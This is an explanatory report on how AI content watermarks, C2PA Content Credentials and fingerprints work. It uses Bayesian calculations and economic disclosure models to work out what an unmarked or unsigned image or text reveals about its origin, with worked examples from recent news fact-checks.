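# What Unlabeled Content Signals When Only Some AI Generators Mark Their Output

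## Watermarks, signatures and labels, and why a file may have none

Generative AI systems now produce pictures, video, speech and writing that people struggle to tell from work made without AI. Some of the companies behind these systems put a machine-readable mark in the output so that software can recognise it later, and some online platforms use that mark to show a visible notice such as "AI-generated". Other companies add no mark. Several camera makers have begun to attach signed records to real photographs. All these files appear in the same feeds, along with files that have lost their marks or signed records.

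In September 2026, a photographer for the news agency AFP caught US President Donald Trump grimacing as a bomber flew over the arrival ceremony for China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump then posted a picture of the scene in which he looked stoic instead. AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* describes the posted picture as apparently altered, and experts in ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026), a German news report, thought so too. Artuch (2026), in *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA*, a fact-check for Spain's public broadcaster, concluded outright that someone had manipulated it with AI.

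A missing "AI-generated" notice does not by itself show that a picture is real, even when other pictures in the same feed carry one. A reader who took AFP's photograph as real because it had no notice would be right, but the same reasoning would lead them to mistake Trump's version for a real photograph if it also arrived without one.

### How the signs get into a file

A mark is any machine-readable sign, in a file or attached to it, that AI made or altered the content. A label is a visible notice, usually one that a platform displays. Germani and Spitale's *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (2026) makes much the same distinction and notes that a label may or may not derive from a mark. A file can also have a mark but no label. In October 2026 a picture of protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower spread widely as a photograph, although Full Fact's *Viral image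 of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) found an invisible watermark in it.

A watermark is a signal inside the content itself, such as a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels of an image, usually too faint for a person to notice. The one in the Eiffel Tower picture was SynthID, which Google DeepMind built and other companies have since adopted. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how it works. An encoder takes a finished image and returns a nearly identical copy with the signal in it. A decoder takes any image and returns a score for whether the signal is there. Training adjusts the two together so as to minimise

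$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon .$$

Here $x$ is an image, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder, and $\tau$ a random everyday change such as compression or cropping. The loss $\ell$ penalises wrong outputs. The first term trains the decoder to output +1 ("marked") for a watermarked image even after the change, and the second trains it to output −1 ("unmarked") for an image that never had the watermark. The constraint keeps the visible difference $d$ between the original and its marked copy below a limit $\epsilon$.

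The engineers then choose the score above which the decoder counts an image as marked. A low threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more unmarked images. Across billions of files, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean tens of millions of wrong flags, so DeepMind aims well below that. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when the threshold was set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images, the version DeepMind offers to partners still recognised 99.72% of marked ones under the harshest settings of 30 ordinary transformations. An attacker trying to remove the watermark would go further than ordinary edits such as cropping. The watermark can also carry a short hidden message, 136 bits in that version, which can distinguish one customer or deployment from another.

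A C2PA manifest works differently, because it is a document attached to the file. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes an open standard for these documents, commonly called Content Credentials. Under its *Content Credentials* specification, the software that creates or edits a file first writes statements, called assertions, about where the file came from, what device captured it and what edits followed. These include a cryptographic hash of the content, a short value computed from the data that stops matching if anyone changes the data at all. The software then wraps the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest.

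A viewer's software checks a manifest by recomputing the hash, comparing it with the recorded one, and using the signer's public key to confirm that nobody has tampered with the statements. To identify the signer, C2PA (2025) relies on X.509 certificates, which also secure websites. A certificate authority vouches for the signer, and a trust list contains the authorities that the software accepts.

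A manifest is a mark if its assertions record that an AI system generated the picture. The same format can also record that a camera took the picture, which makes the manifest evidence for a real recording. "Signing authentic media" means attaching this second kind of manifest at capture or publication.

A fingerprint, finally, adds nothing to the file. Software computes a hash from the content and looks for a match in a database. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), separates hard hashes, which match only exact copies, from soft hashes, which tolerate minor edits. Soft hashes sometimes match unrelated files, so the study recommends that a person review the matches. With either kind, a search can only find what somebody stored beforehand, so an image that nobody registered returns no match whether a camera or a model made it.

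Fingerprints can also help recover a lost manifest. If a copy is stored online, a fingerprint match or an identification number in a watermark can lead to it. Young and colleagues favour the watermark because it survives handling that would strip the manifest, and the recovered manifest supplies signed details that don't fit in a watermark.

Text is harder to mark than images. Many details in a picture can change without anyone noticing, but in a sentence, Srinivasan (2024) writes in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, "what you read is all there is". Text watermarks therefore influence the model's choice of words as it writes. SynthID compares candidate words in rounds under a hidden scoring rule, and the words it selects form a statistical pattern that a detector can find. This works only where the model has a real choice. Srinivasan gives the examples of a children's story, which can go in countless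 directions, working code, which allows less freedom, and a faithful copy of the Declaration of Independence, which allows none. Heavy rewriting or translation weakens the pattern, and short passages may contain too little of it. A manifest needs a container such as a PDF, so it is lost when the text is copied and pasted.

### Origin and truth

All of this concerns where a file came from, which alone neither proves nor disproves that the event it seems to show happened. A genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago may circulate with a caption placing it in last night's storm. The signature would verify even though the caption was false, but a signed capture date could expose the discrepancy if someone checked it. C2PA acknowledges in its own explainer that provenance information alone cannot establish that content is accurate. According to Young and colleagues, the value of a valid record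 depends on how much the viewer trusts whoever signed it.

An AI image can also illustrate something true. In September 2026, a sharp picture circulated of suspects under arrest near the British air base RAF Fairford. Lead Stories' *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) reports that it contained a SynthID watermark pointing to OpenAI's tools, and that its maker had probably started from a blurry photo of the actual arrest. The arrest was real, but the fine detail in the faces may not be accurate, because sharpening software has to fill in what the blur left out.

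Sometimes a fake image shows a real event with a false detail. Fortune (2026) describes how the official White House account posted an image of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to show her in tears after her arrest, when the Homeland Security Secretary's account had already posted the original. In other cases, nobody knows whether the event happened. Summers, in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, found a SynthID watermark in a picture of an elderly French couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped and robbed. The watermark established the picture's origin, but Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) still described the robbery itself as unconfirmed.

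A mark can mislead even about origin, because it does not measure how much the AI did. In November 2026 Representative Ro Khanna of California posted a picture of an afternoon watching football with his father, and OpenAI's verification tool detected a SynthID watermark in it. Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the picture, and he posted a second version with those photos blocked out instead. The tool found no watermark in the second version, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026). The tool can therefore give the same result for a wholly invented scene and a family snapshot with a few blurred patches. Young and colleagues want verification sites to show where in a picture the edits occurred, which would help in cases like Khanna's.

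### Why a checker may find no mark

When a checker finds no mark in a file, there are five ordinary explanations.

- The file is authentic. A camera or microphone recorded it and no AI tool altered it. This is what Khanna said of his second picture, and the clean result fits, though OpenAI's tool could speak only to OpenAI's own software. Lead Stories also ran the picture through Hive, a detector that estimates whether content looks AI-made, and Hive judged AI content unlikely.
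- The generator does not mark. Germani and Spitale note that open-source models, among others, may include no watermark. Once a developer has released a model for download, anyone can run it on a private machine, out of the developer's sight. Even a compliant generator, one whose provider marks its output by law or by choice, may let some pictures through unmarked. SynthID skips near-uniform images and flat-coloured logos, for example, because the signal would show.
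- Somebody removed the mark on purpose, whether by deleting the metadata or by processing the image until the watermark failed.
- The mark got lost in ordinary handling. A screenshot copies the pixels and leaves the manifest behind, and many platforms strip metadata when a user uploads a file. Gowal and colleagues remark that this often happens by accident. A robust watermark usually survives such treatment, so a file can lose its manifest and keep its watermark.
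- The mark is there, but nobody with the right detector looked. Srinivasan observed in 2024 that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark, which leaves a checker trying one tool after another without ever knowing whether the right one was among them. SynthID's spread to OpenAI, ElevenLabs and NVIDIA by May 2026 has eased this problem without ending it. Access is uneven as well: some detectors are public, some go only to trusted parties such as journalists and platforms, and some stay inside the company.

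All five look the same to the person looking at the picture. They can also combine. An image may start with both a manifest and a watermark, lose the manifest on upload, and end up on a platform that has no decoder for the watermark.

Someone reading a feed can tell less about a file than someone who checks it for marks, because the reader sees only labels. A label may be missing for any of the reasons a mark may be missing, or because the platform read the mark but didn't display a label.

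### Marking, signing and the four classes of file

There are two ways to reduce the ambiguity. One is to mark synthetic output, so that fewer AI-made files look like ordinary ones, which depends on the companies that build generators. The other is to sign authentic media, so that a real photograph can carry positive evidence of where it came from, which depends on camera makers and publishers. Both also depend on everyone who handles the files along the way.

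Google uses both watermarks and signatures. It puts SynthID watermarks in its AI images, and Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that its Pixel 10 phones attach signed Content Credentials to every JPEG photo taken with the phone's own camera app. A security chip in the phone holds the signing keys. Each key signs only one picture, so nobody can use the keys to link an anonymous photo to one that its owner posted under a real name. Lynch and Hanna reject the usual division into "AI" and "not AI". They argue that people who see labels on synthetic pictures wrongly assume the unlabeled ones are real, and they would instead sort media by whether it comes with verifiable proof of how it was made.

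With both practices in use, a file falls into one of four classes:

| Class | What a checker can read | How a file gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | A sign that AI made or altered it | The Eiffel Tower picture; Khanna's first photo |
| Signed | A signed record of a real recording | A Pixel 10 photo straight from the camera app |
| Both | A signed record of a recording, plus a sign of AI editing | A Pixel 10 photo that its owner then edits with AI in Google Photos |
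| Neither | Nothing | An old family photo; output from a generator that does not mark; a file that lost its mark or signature |

Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material, which would make the "both" class more important than it may look today. A yes-or-no label for AI is of little use for such mixtures, and the viewer needs the edit history.

Files with no watermark, signature or label include both honest photographs from cameras that do not sign and fakes from generators that do not mark, and checking for marks cannot separate them. C2PA's explainer addresses whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and its answer begins "Maybe." C2PA adds that signing is optional and that it does not intend a two-tier system in which unsigned files automatically count for less. Young and colleagues share this worry and call for research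 and media literacy work so that people do not dismiss legitimate photographs merely because they lack a provenance record.

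## How much a missing mark tells you: the probabilities

Checking a file for marks cannot distinguish a real photograph from a fake made with a generator that does not mark its output. But with a few numbers, we can calculate how often an unmarked file is AI-made using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose that AI made 400 of 1,000 pictures and cameras took the other 600, and that a checker finds a mark in half of the AI pictures and in none of the real ones. That leaves 800 unmarked pictures, 200 of them AI-made. An unmarked picture therefore has a 25% chance of being AI-made, down from 40% before the check. These inputs, like most of those that follow, are round numbers chosen for illustration.

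The general formula needs three quantities. The base rate $p$ is the share of AI-made items before anyone looks for a mark. The effective coverage $k$ is the share of AI-made items in which the checker finds one. And $f$ is the share of authentic items in which the checker finds a mark that should not be there. Of all items, a fraction $p(1-k)$ are AI-made and show no mark, and a fraction $(1-p)(1-f)$ are authentic and show no mark, so

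$$P(\text{AI-made}\mid\text{no mark})=\frac{p(1-k)}{p(1-k)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With $p=0.4$ and $f=0$, the probability is 25% at 50% coverage, as above, and about 6% at 90% coverage. With no coverage, it stays at 40% because the check could not have found anything.

The same result is often easier to use in odds form, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) works out this form for courts and military commanders. In its example, a positive result from a verifier with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of about 99.

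A missing mark multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by $(1-k)/(1-f)$. If $k$ is 0.5 and $f$ is 0.01, finding a mark multiplies those odds by 50, while finding none only about halves them. For a missing mark to cut the odds tenfold, coverage must be about 90%. A detector can therefore give strong evidence when it finds a mark but weak evidence when it doesn't. Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* reaches a similar conclusion about the text watermark in Anthropic's Claude models: "A miss says almost nothing".

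### What effective coverage is made of

A checker finds a mark only if three things have gone right, so coverage is a product:

$$k=\text{applied}\times\text{survived}\times\text{read}.$$

"Applied" is the share of AI-made items that got a mark. "Survived" is the share of those that still had the mark when they reached the checker, and "read" is the share of surviving marks that the checker's tools detect. Even with fairly high shares of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their product $k$ is only about 0.5.

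Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives six reasons why Claude's output might show no mark, and they fit these factors well. A mark may never have been applied because the model predates marking, the platform or file type doesn't support it, or a developer ran certain older models with unusual settings for how they choose words. A mark that was applied may not survive heavy editing of a text or the loss of a file's metadata, and a passage may be too short for a mark to be read reliably. Search Engine Journal adds that the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking does not require a watermark in free-form text under 200 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes.

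"Applied" is an average over generators that mark their output at very different rates. Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery, so Google's figure is close to 1. For a downloaded model with no watermark, it is 0. An average of 0.8 can therefore mean that four fifths of the items come from generators that mark everything and the rest from generators that mark nothing.

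"Read" depends on who is checking. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to look for Claude's signed record in a file, but only selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and some businesses, can use its text-watermark detector. For anyone else, such as a teacher without access, "read" is zero for Claude's text, and so is $k$, so seeing no mark in an essay is not a test of whether Claude wrote it.

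Even a checker with access learns about only one provider, so a clean result does not confirm that a human wrote the text, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains. Suppose Claude produced a fifth of the AI-made text in a collection. A flawless Claude detector would then have a coverage of 0.2 for AI text as a whole. If the base rate of AI text were 40%, a clean result would lower the probability that a given text was AI-made only to about 35%.

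Detectors also vary widely in how well they read undamaged marks. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) generated 30 watermarked texts with each of three methods and ran the detectors on the unedited texts. The detectors missed 21, 25 and 24 of the 30. The last figure is for an open-source version of SynthID's text watermark, not Google's own system, and samples this small leave wide margins of error. But Tamim and Khan also cite a larger benchmark, Liang and colleagues' WaterPark (2025), in which SynthID's detection rate on clean text was 99.8%. A value for "read" taken from one of these SynthID tests could be wrong by a factor of five for the other.

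The SynthID detector can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and it returned "uncertain" for all 24 misses. Reporting these as "no watermark found" would make an inconclusive test look like a negative one.

Running more detectors helps less than it may seem. Suppose that half of all AI-made items carry marks, and that each of two detectors independently catches 80% of the marked ones. One detector gives a coverage of 0.4, and the two together give 0.48. More detectors can't raise coverage above 0.5, because the other half of the items have no marks to detect. A checker who treated the two clean results as independent across all AI-made items would multiply the miss rates, 0.6 by 0.6, to get 0.36, and wrongly conclude that coverage was 0.64.

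### Authentic files that test positive

The false-mark rate $f$ has little effect while it is small. At 1%, it raises the 25% in the first example to 25.2%. Higher rates have more effect, and a detector's actual rate on the material in question may differ from its advertised rate.

Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, set watermark detectors to a nominal false-positive rate of 1% and ran them on content with no watermark. The version of the SynthID text detector they tested flagged about 34% of Python code and 11% of emails, but stayed near 1% on other text. The rates differ because engineers calibrate the detector's threshold on a sample of unwatermarked text, and the threshold works only for text that resembles that sample.

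If $f$ is 34% and the other inputs are unchanged, the probability that an unmarked item is AI-made is about 34% instead of 25%, and a marked item is AI-made only about half the time. If $f$ equalled $k$, neither a mark nor its absence would be evidence of origin.

Dao and colleagues found a second problem, which involves the secret key a watermark depends on. Many schemes guarantee their false-positive rate only as an average over all the keys a provider might have drawn. Suppose nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The guaranteed average is 1%, but a provider draws one key and uses it on everything, so its actual rate is either zero or 10%.

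Image detectors' false-positive rates can also differ from their nominal rates, though the gap was smaller in one recent test. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) used 100 unmarked images to set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, then tested those thresholds on 500 others. Five of the seven methods had false-positive rates between 1.7% and 3.4%, and the other two were close to 1%.

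Some watermarks carry a long enough message to allow a much stricter test. If the checker knows which $n$ bits to expect, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) gives the chance that at least $b$ of them match in a file with no watermark:

$$P=\sum_{i=b}^{n}\binom{n}{i}2^{-n}.$$

With 16 bits, even a perfect match happens by chance about once in 65,000 files, so 16 bits can't meet a target of one in a million, and 20 bits barely can. But the formula assumes that a decoder running on unmarked content returns independent bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. This assumption needs checking on real files because, in tests by Dao and colleagues, image watermarks with many of the keys produced false matches more often than the theory predicted.

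### Deceptive items and the average

So far, $k$ has been one figure for all AI-made items. That is good enough for estimating how many unmarked pictures in a feed are AI-made, but it is a poor guide to how many were made to fool someone, because anyone passing off a fake as real has a reason to avoid or remove the mark.

Suppose the 400 AI-made items in the earlier example of 1,000 include 380 ordinary items, such as illustrations and jokes, and 20 deceptive ones, and that a checker can find a mark in only one of the 20. Coverage of the ordinary items might then rise from 50% to 95% if the large companies all marked their output and platforms could read the marks.

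| | Ordinary coverage 50% | Ordinary coverage 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic, unmarked | 600 | 600 |
| Ordinary AI, unmarked | 190 | 19 |
| Deceptive AI, unmarked | 19 | 19 |
| All unmarked items | 809 | 638 |
| AI-made share of unmarked items | 26% | 6% |
| Deceptive share of unmarked items | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Deceptive share of unmarked AI items | 9% | 50% |

The chance that an unmarked item is AI-made has fallen by three quarters, which is a great success by the usual measure. But the chance that an unmarked item is deceptive has risen slightly, from 2.3% to 3.0%, and half of the unmarked AI items are now deceptive.

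The pile contains the same 19 deceptive items as before, but their share has risen from 2.3% to 3.0% because harmless items have left it. That rise is not alarming by itself. The danger is that readers who notice how rarely unmarked pictures turn out to be AI-made may grow less careful about all of them, including the 19. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, warn that casual readers may assume that unflagged posts are real. Measuring how far people make that assumption would require experiments.

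Young and colleagues describe a similar paradox for software that guesses from a file's content whether AI made it. The better these detectors get, the more people trust them, so the fakes that the best detectors miss are likely to do the most damage.

There are good reasons to expect a figure as low as one marked item in 20 for deceptive content. Young and colleagues state flatly that malicious content from open-source models will not carry marks, and Susser and colleagues expect small providers and people who remove marks to create blind spots. But deceivers can be careless or use whichever app is at hand. The fake Eiffel Tower photograph still had its SynthID watermark. Better marking does reduce this risk when it reaches the deceptive items too. If checkers could find marks in half of them, the right-hand column would contain 10 deceptive items instead of 19, and the deceptive share of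 unmarked items would fall to 1.6%.

### A missing signature

The same reasoning works for signed authentic media, but the result goes the other way. Let $a$ be the share of authentic items that carry a signed record of their capture or publication, and assume for now that nobody has managed to attach such a record to a fake. Then every AI-made item is unsigned, and so is a fraction $1-a$ of the authentic ones:

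$$P(\text{AI-made}\mid\text{no signature})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-a)}.$$

If 40% of items are AI-generated, the probability that an unsigned item is AI-generated is about 40% when 2% of authentic items carry signatures, 57% when half do, and 87% when 90% do. In the last case, 460 of the 1,000 items are unsigned, and only 60 of those are real. As more photographers sign their work, those who don't look more suspicious, even though they have done nothing differently.

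Susser and colleagues think a signing system needs this suspicion. Anyone can strip the metadata from a file, and people will keep benefiting from doing so unless checkers treat missing metadata as a warning sign. Checkers can reasonably do that only if nearly all content, real or synthetic, carries a signed record. Young and colleagues think most files will have nothing to verify until C2PA becomes more common. They also expect people to become more sceptical of media without provenance as they get used to seeing media with it.

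But $a$ is also an average, and it doesn't show which people leave their recordings unsigned. Signing may be nearly universal among news agencies and owners of new phones but rare in a poor or besieged region. Suppose that 90% of authentic recordings worldwide carry a signature, but only 2% of those from one war zone do. If the base rate there is also 40%, an unsigned video from that war zone has about a 40% chance of being AI-made. A fact-checker who used the worldwide figure would put the chance at 87%. That mistake would harm people like those Young and colleagues discuss, who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools.

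### Neither marked nor signed

Many real files will have neither a mark nor a signature. Leaving false marks and forged signatures aside, the chance that such a file is AI-made is

$$P(\text{AI-made}\mid\text{neither})=\frac{p(1-k)}{p(1-k)+(1-p)(1-a)}.$$

Marking takes AI-made items out of this group and signing takes authentic ones out, so the two practices pull the answer in opposite directions. With a base rate of 40%:

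| | 2% of authentic items signed | 50% signed | 90% signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI items marked | 40% | 57% | 87% |
| 50% of AI items marked | 25% | 40% | 77% |
| 95% of AI items marked | 3% | 6% | 25% |

If half of the AI items carry marks and half of the authentic ones carry signatures, the probability that a file with neither is AI-made is 40%, the same as the base rate. This happens whenever $k$ equals $a$. Even if both systems work well, finding neither sign then gives the checker no information about whether AI made the file.

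Under the earlier split between ordinary and deceptive items, the 25% at the left of the middle row and the 25% in the bottom right-hand corner correspond to very different shares of deceptive items. With half of the ordinary AI items marked and 2% of the authentic items signed, 797 of the 1,000 items have neither sign, and 19 of those (2.4%) are deceptive. With 95% of the ordinary AI items marked and 90% of the authentic items signed, only 98 items have neither sign, and the same 19 deceptive items make up 19% of them. (The AI share of this smaller group is 39% instead of 25% because the deceptive items lower average coverage to about 90%.) A fact-checker then has far fewer files to check, but the owners of the 60 authentic files still in the group are worse off, because a file in that group is more likely to be deceptive.

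### Which of these numbers anyone can know

Some inputs can be measured. Testers can find $f$ by running a detector on files they know to be authentic, as long as these are the same sort of files it will be used on. To find "survived" and "read", they can mark some files, pass them through the platforms in question and check which marks a detector still recovers. "Applied" and $a$ are harder to measure, because testers need to know which generators mark and which cameras sign, and also how much of the material comes from each. Coverage of deceptive items is the hardest, because fakes that nobody has caught are missing from every count.

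The base rate may be partly recoverable from the marks themselves. Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content a platform or university has than to judging single items, much as health officials test wastewater to follow a disease through a town. If a share $q$ of all items tests positive, then $q=pk+(1-p)f$, and so

$$p=\frac{q-f}{k-f}.$$

If 20% of a platform's pictures test positive, with $f=0$ and $k=0.5$, then AI made 40% of them. But if true coverage is only 25%, AI made 80%. A count of marks is therefore not enough to distinguish a platform with little AI content from one with a lot of unmarked AI content.

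A base rate that is accurate for a whole platform may be wrong for a particular file. The right base rate is the one for files of the same kind that reach the checker in the same way. In a family's holiday album, it might be 2%. A missing mark at 50% coverage would lower that to about 1%, and few people would need the test. For war footage, the base rate depends on the event, the account that posted the clip, and why the clip came to a fact-checker's attention, and the share of deceptive items matters more than the share of AI items overall.

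What a detector's result means for a student essay depends on how many of the essays AI wrote. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and clears 95% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector flags about 590, of which only 95, or 16%, are AI-written. If AI wrote half of them, 95% of the flagged essays are AI-written. Schnell calculates these shares only for flagged essays, but the same assumptions give the shares for cleared ones. In the first case, 5 of the 9,410 cleared essays are AI-written, or about one in 1,900. In the second, 250 of 5,000 are, or one in 20.

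Those figures assume a detector far more sensitive than many watermark checks. At 50% coverage and no false marks, if AI wrote 80% of the essays, an essay with no mark would still have a two-in-three chance of being AI-written. A teacher usually wants to know whether the named author did the work, which is a slightly different question. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* points out that the absence of a watermark does not mean they did.

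*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which concerns academic publishing, argues that where violations are rare and the text is short, most accusations based on a guess will be wrong, and each wrong one harms an innocent person. It therefore recommends that a report on suspected AI use state its prior assumptions, the evidence it used, the evidence it lacked and the resulting probability, and that checkers be allowed to answer "insufficient evidence".

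## Why creators and companies mark, sign or stay silent: economic models

Photographers, AI companies and platforms decide whether a file has a mark or a signature, and their decisions depend partly on what viewers think of a file without one. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1980s, usually in models where a seller knows more about the goods than the buyer.

### When silence is bad news

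Suppose used cars are worth anything from nothing to $10,000, with every value equally likely, and each seller has a certificate that proves the car's value and can be shown for free. If no seller showed one, buyers would pay the average, $5,000, so every seller with a car worth more than that would show the certificate. Buyers would then know that the remaining cars were worth less than $5,000, and would pay $2,500 for them. Sellers with cars worth more than $2,500 would now show their certificates too, and this would continue until only the owner of a worthless car had no reason to show one.

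Economists call this argument unraveling. Sanford Grossman worked it out in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). It requires certificates that are free to show and impossible to forge. Buyers must also know that every seller has one and expect the worst of any seller who keeps quiet.

In *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), Boyan Jovanovic assumed that disclosure costs money. If showing a certificate costs $1,000, the unraveling stops at cars worth $2,000. The owner of a $2,000 car would have $1,000 left after paying to disclose, and would also get $1,000 by staying silent, because cars below $2,000 are worth $1,000 on average. Everyone with a worse car stays silent.

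Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), kept disclosure free but supposed that some people have nothing to disclose. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller lacks a certificate or is hiding a bad one. If a share $q$ of the car sellers have certificates, they show them only when the car is worth more than this fraction of the top price:

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

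When half of the sellers have certificates, the cutoff is about $4,140. When 90% do, it is still about $2,400.

Both obstacles apply to photographs. Signing takes equipment and effort, and it may reveal things the photographer wants to keep private. Many owners of real pictures also have no signed record to show, because their camera doesn't sign or a platform stripped the record. Viewers therefore can't treat every unsigned picture as a fake, and someone whose record shows embarrassing edits can delete it and be mistaken for the owner of an old camera.

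### Signing real footage

Signing a real photograph benefits its owner, so the practice may spread without anyone requiring it. If viewers' confidence that a picture is real is measured from 0 to 1, a signature that nobody can forge raises it to 1. Without a signature, their confidence equals the probability that an unsigned picture is real. The owner's gain from signing is therefore the probability that an unsigned picture is AI-made.

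With a base rate of 40%, this gain is 0.4 when nobody signs and rises as more people sign. Suppose signing lowers every owner's payoff by 0.6 on the same scale.

| Share of real pictures already signed | Gain from signing, no AI items marked | Gain from signing, half of AI items marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 56% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 78% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

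If no AI items carry marks, nobody starts signing, because the first signer would pay 0.6 to gain 0.4. At 90% adoption, every signer continues, because stopping would save 0.6 but lose 0.87. Signers drop out if adoption is below a tipping point of about 56%, and the remaining owners join in if it is above that. Two societies with the same cameras and costs could therefore end up with no signing or universal signing, depending on their initial level of adoption.

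The right-hand column shows that marking AI output weakens the incentive to sign. If half of AI items carry marks, people are more likely to believe an unsigned real picture, so its owner gains less by signing it, and the tipping point rises to about 78%. For companies that promote both practices, as Google does, more marking therefore makes signing harder to promote.

In this example, pushing adoption past the tipping point would leave photographers worse off. Before anyone signs, viewers give each real picture a confidence of 0.6 and its owner pays nothing. Once everyone signs, each real picture gets full confidence of 1, but its owner is left with 0.4 after the signing cost of 0.6. The same is true whenever signing costs more than the base rate, which is also the only case where signing can't start without a push. The argument for a push must therefore rest on the benefit to viewers, who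 can then tell real pictures from fake ones. That benefit may well be large, but photographers don't receive it.

The sharp tipping point comes from assuming that everyone has the same cost. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no AI items carry marks, the 40% of owners with costs below 0.4 sign at once. Their signing raises the gain to about 0.53, which brings in more owners, and adoption settles at two thirds. This seems closer to what might happen with real photographers, since a news agency can sign at low cost and gains a lot from being believed. But a witness who could be identified by a signed record and arrested may face a cost above 1. That witness would not sign at any level of adoption, and each new signer makes the witness's unsigned footage a little harder to believe.

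The example also assumes that every viewer can see the signature. If only half of them use software that shows it, the gain is halved and never exceeds 0.5, so at a cost of 0.6 nobody would sign even if everyone else did. Device makers can avoid much of this problem by signing by default, as Google's Pixel 10 camera app does, because the owner then has nothing to decide and bears hardly any cost.

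### Leaving AI output unmarked

An AI mark often hurts the person whose file carries it, and it makes a fake useless to someone who wants to pass it off as real. If 40% of pictures are AI-generated and none are signed, increasing the share of AI pictures that carry a mark from zero to 95% raises viewers' confidence that an unmarked picture is real from 60% to 97%, provided they reason from these averages. A deceiver who avoids the mark gets all of that confidence for a fake, so an unmarked fake becomes more valuable as everyone else's marking improves.

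Unraveling leads people to disclose only when audiences treat silence as a bad sign. A missing AI mark makes content look real, so unraveling can't force deceivers to disclose that they used AI. Owners of real footage have more reason to sign it as others do, but when more companies mark their AI output, people who want to deceive have more reason to find a generator that doesn't.

Widespread signing would reduce what deceivers gain. At 95% coverage, if owners signed 90% of real pictures, viewers' confidence that a picture with neither a mark nor a signature is real would fall from 97% to 75%. The owners of unsigned real pictures would lose the same amount of trust.

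Honest users can also have reasons not to disclose AI use. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) interviewed two creators and four social media viewers. One creator, who made finance and economics posts for an online magazine, had used AI to extend images to fit a layout and had not disclosed it. The creator considered the edits minor and feared that people who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Two creators are far too few to show how common this worry is, but it has some basis. The paper cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required.

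They then built a system meant to give creators a reason to disclose. Creators record which parts of an image AI changed and why, and these disclosures form a public history. In a test with 15 creators and 15 viewers, viewers used these histories to judge trustworthiness, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. The prospect of a good reputation might persuade a creator who edits honestly and plans to keep posting to disclose, but it gives little incentive to someone who opens an account to spread one fake.

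Many people don't care whether their AI pictures carry a mark, so the generator's default setting determines whether they get one. Others want a mark. Susser and colleagues point out that a company paying for AI services may welcome watermarks, though its staff may not, because watermarks can help it measure how much the staff use those services.

### When a platform requires disclosure

A platform can try to change creators' incentives by requiring them to label AI content and punishing those it catches hiding it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform such as YouTube that chooses between this rule and relying only on its own detector.

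Each creator makes one item. A human-made item costs $c$ to produce and has quality 1. An AI-made item costs $\delta c$, with $\delta$ below 1, and has quality $v$, which may be higher or lower than 1. An item earns revenue in proportion to what viewers think it is worth. The platform keeps a share $r$ of that revenue, and the creator gets the rest.

Viewers value an item labeled as AI at only $\phi v$. The factor $\phi$ varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, because some audiences mind AI much more than others. The platform's detector recognises an AI item with probability $\beta$, and the platform labels the items it recognises. If there is no disclosure rule, a creator who uses AI can expect to earn

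$$(1-r)\big[\beta\phi v+(1-\beta)v\big]-\delta c .$$

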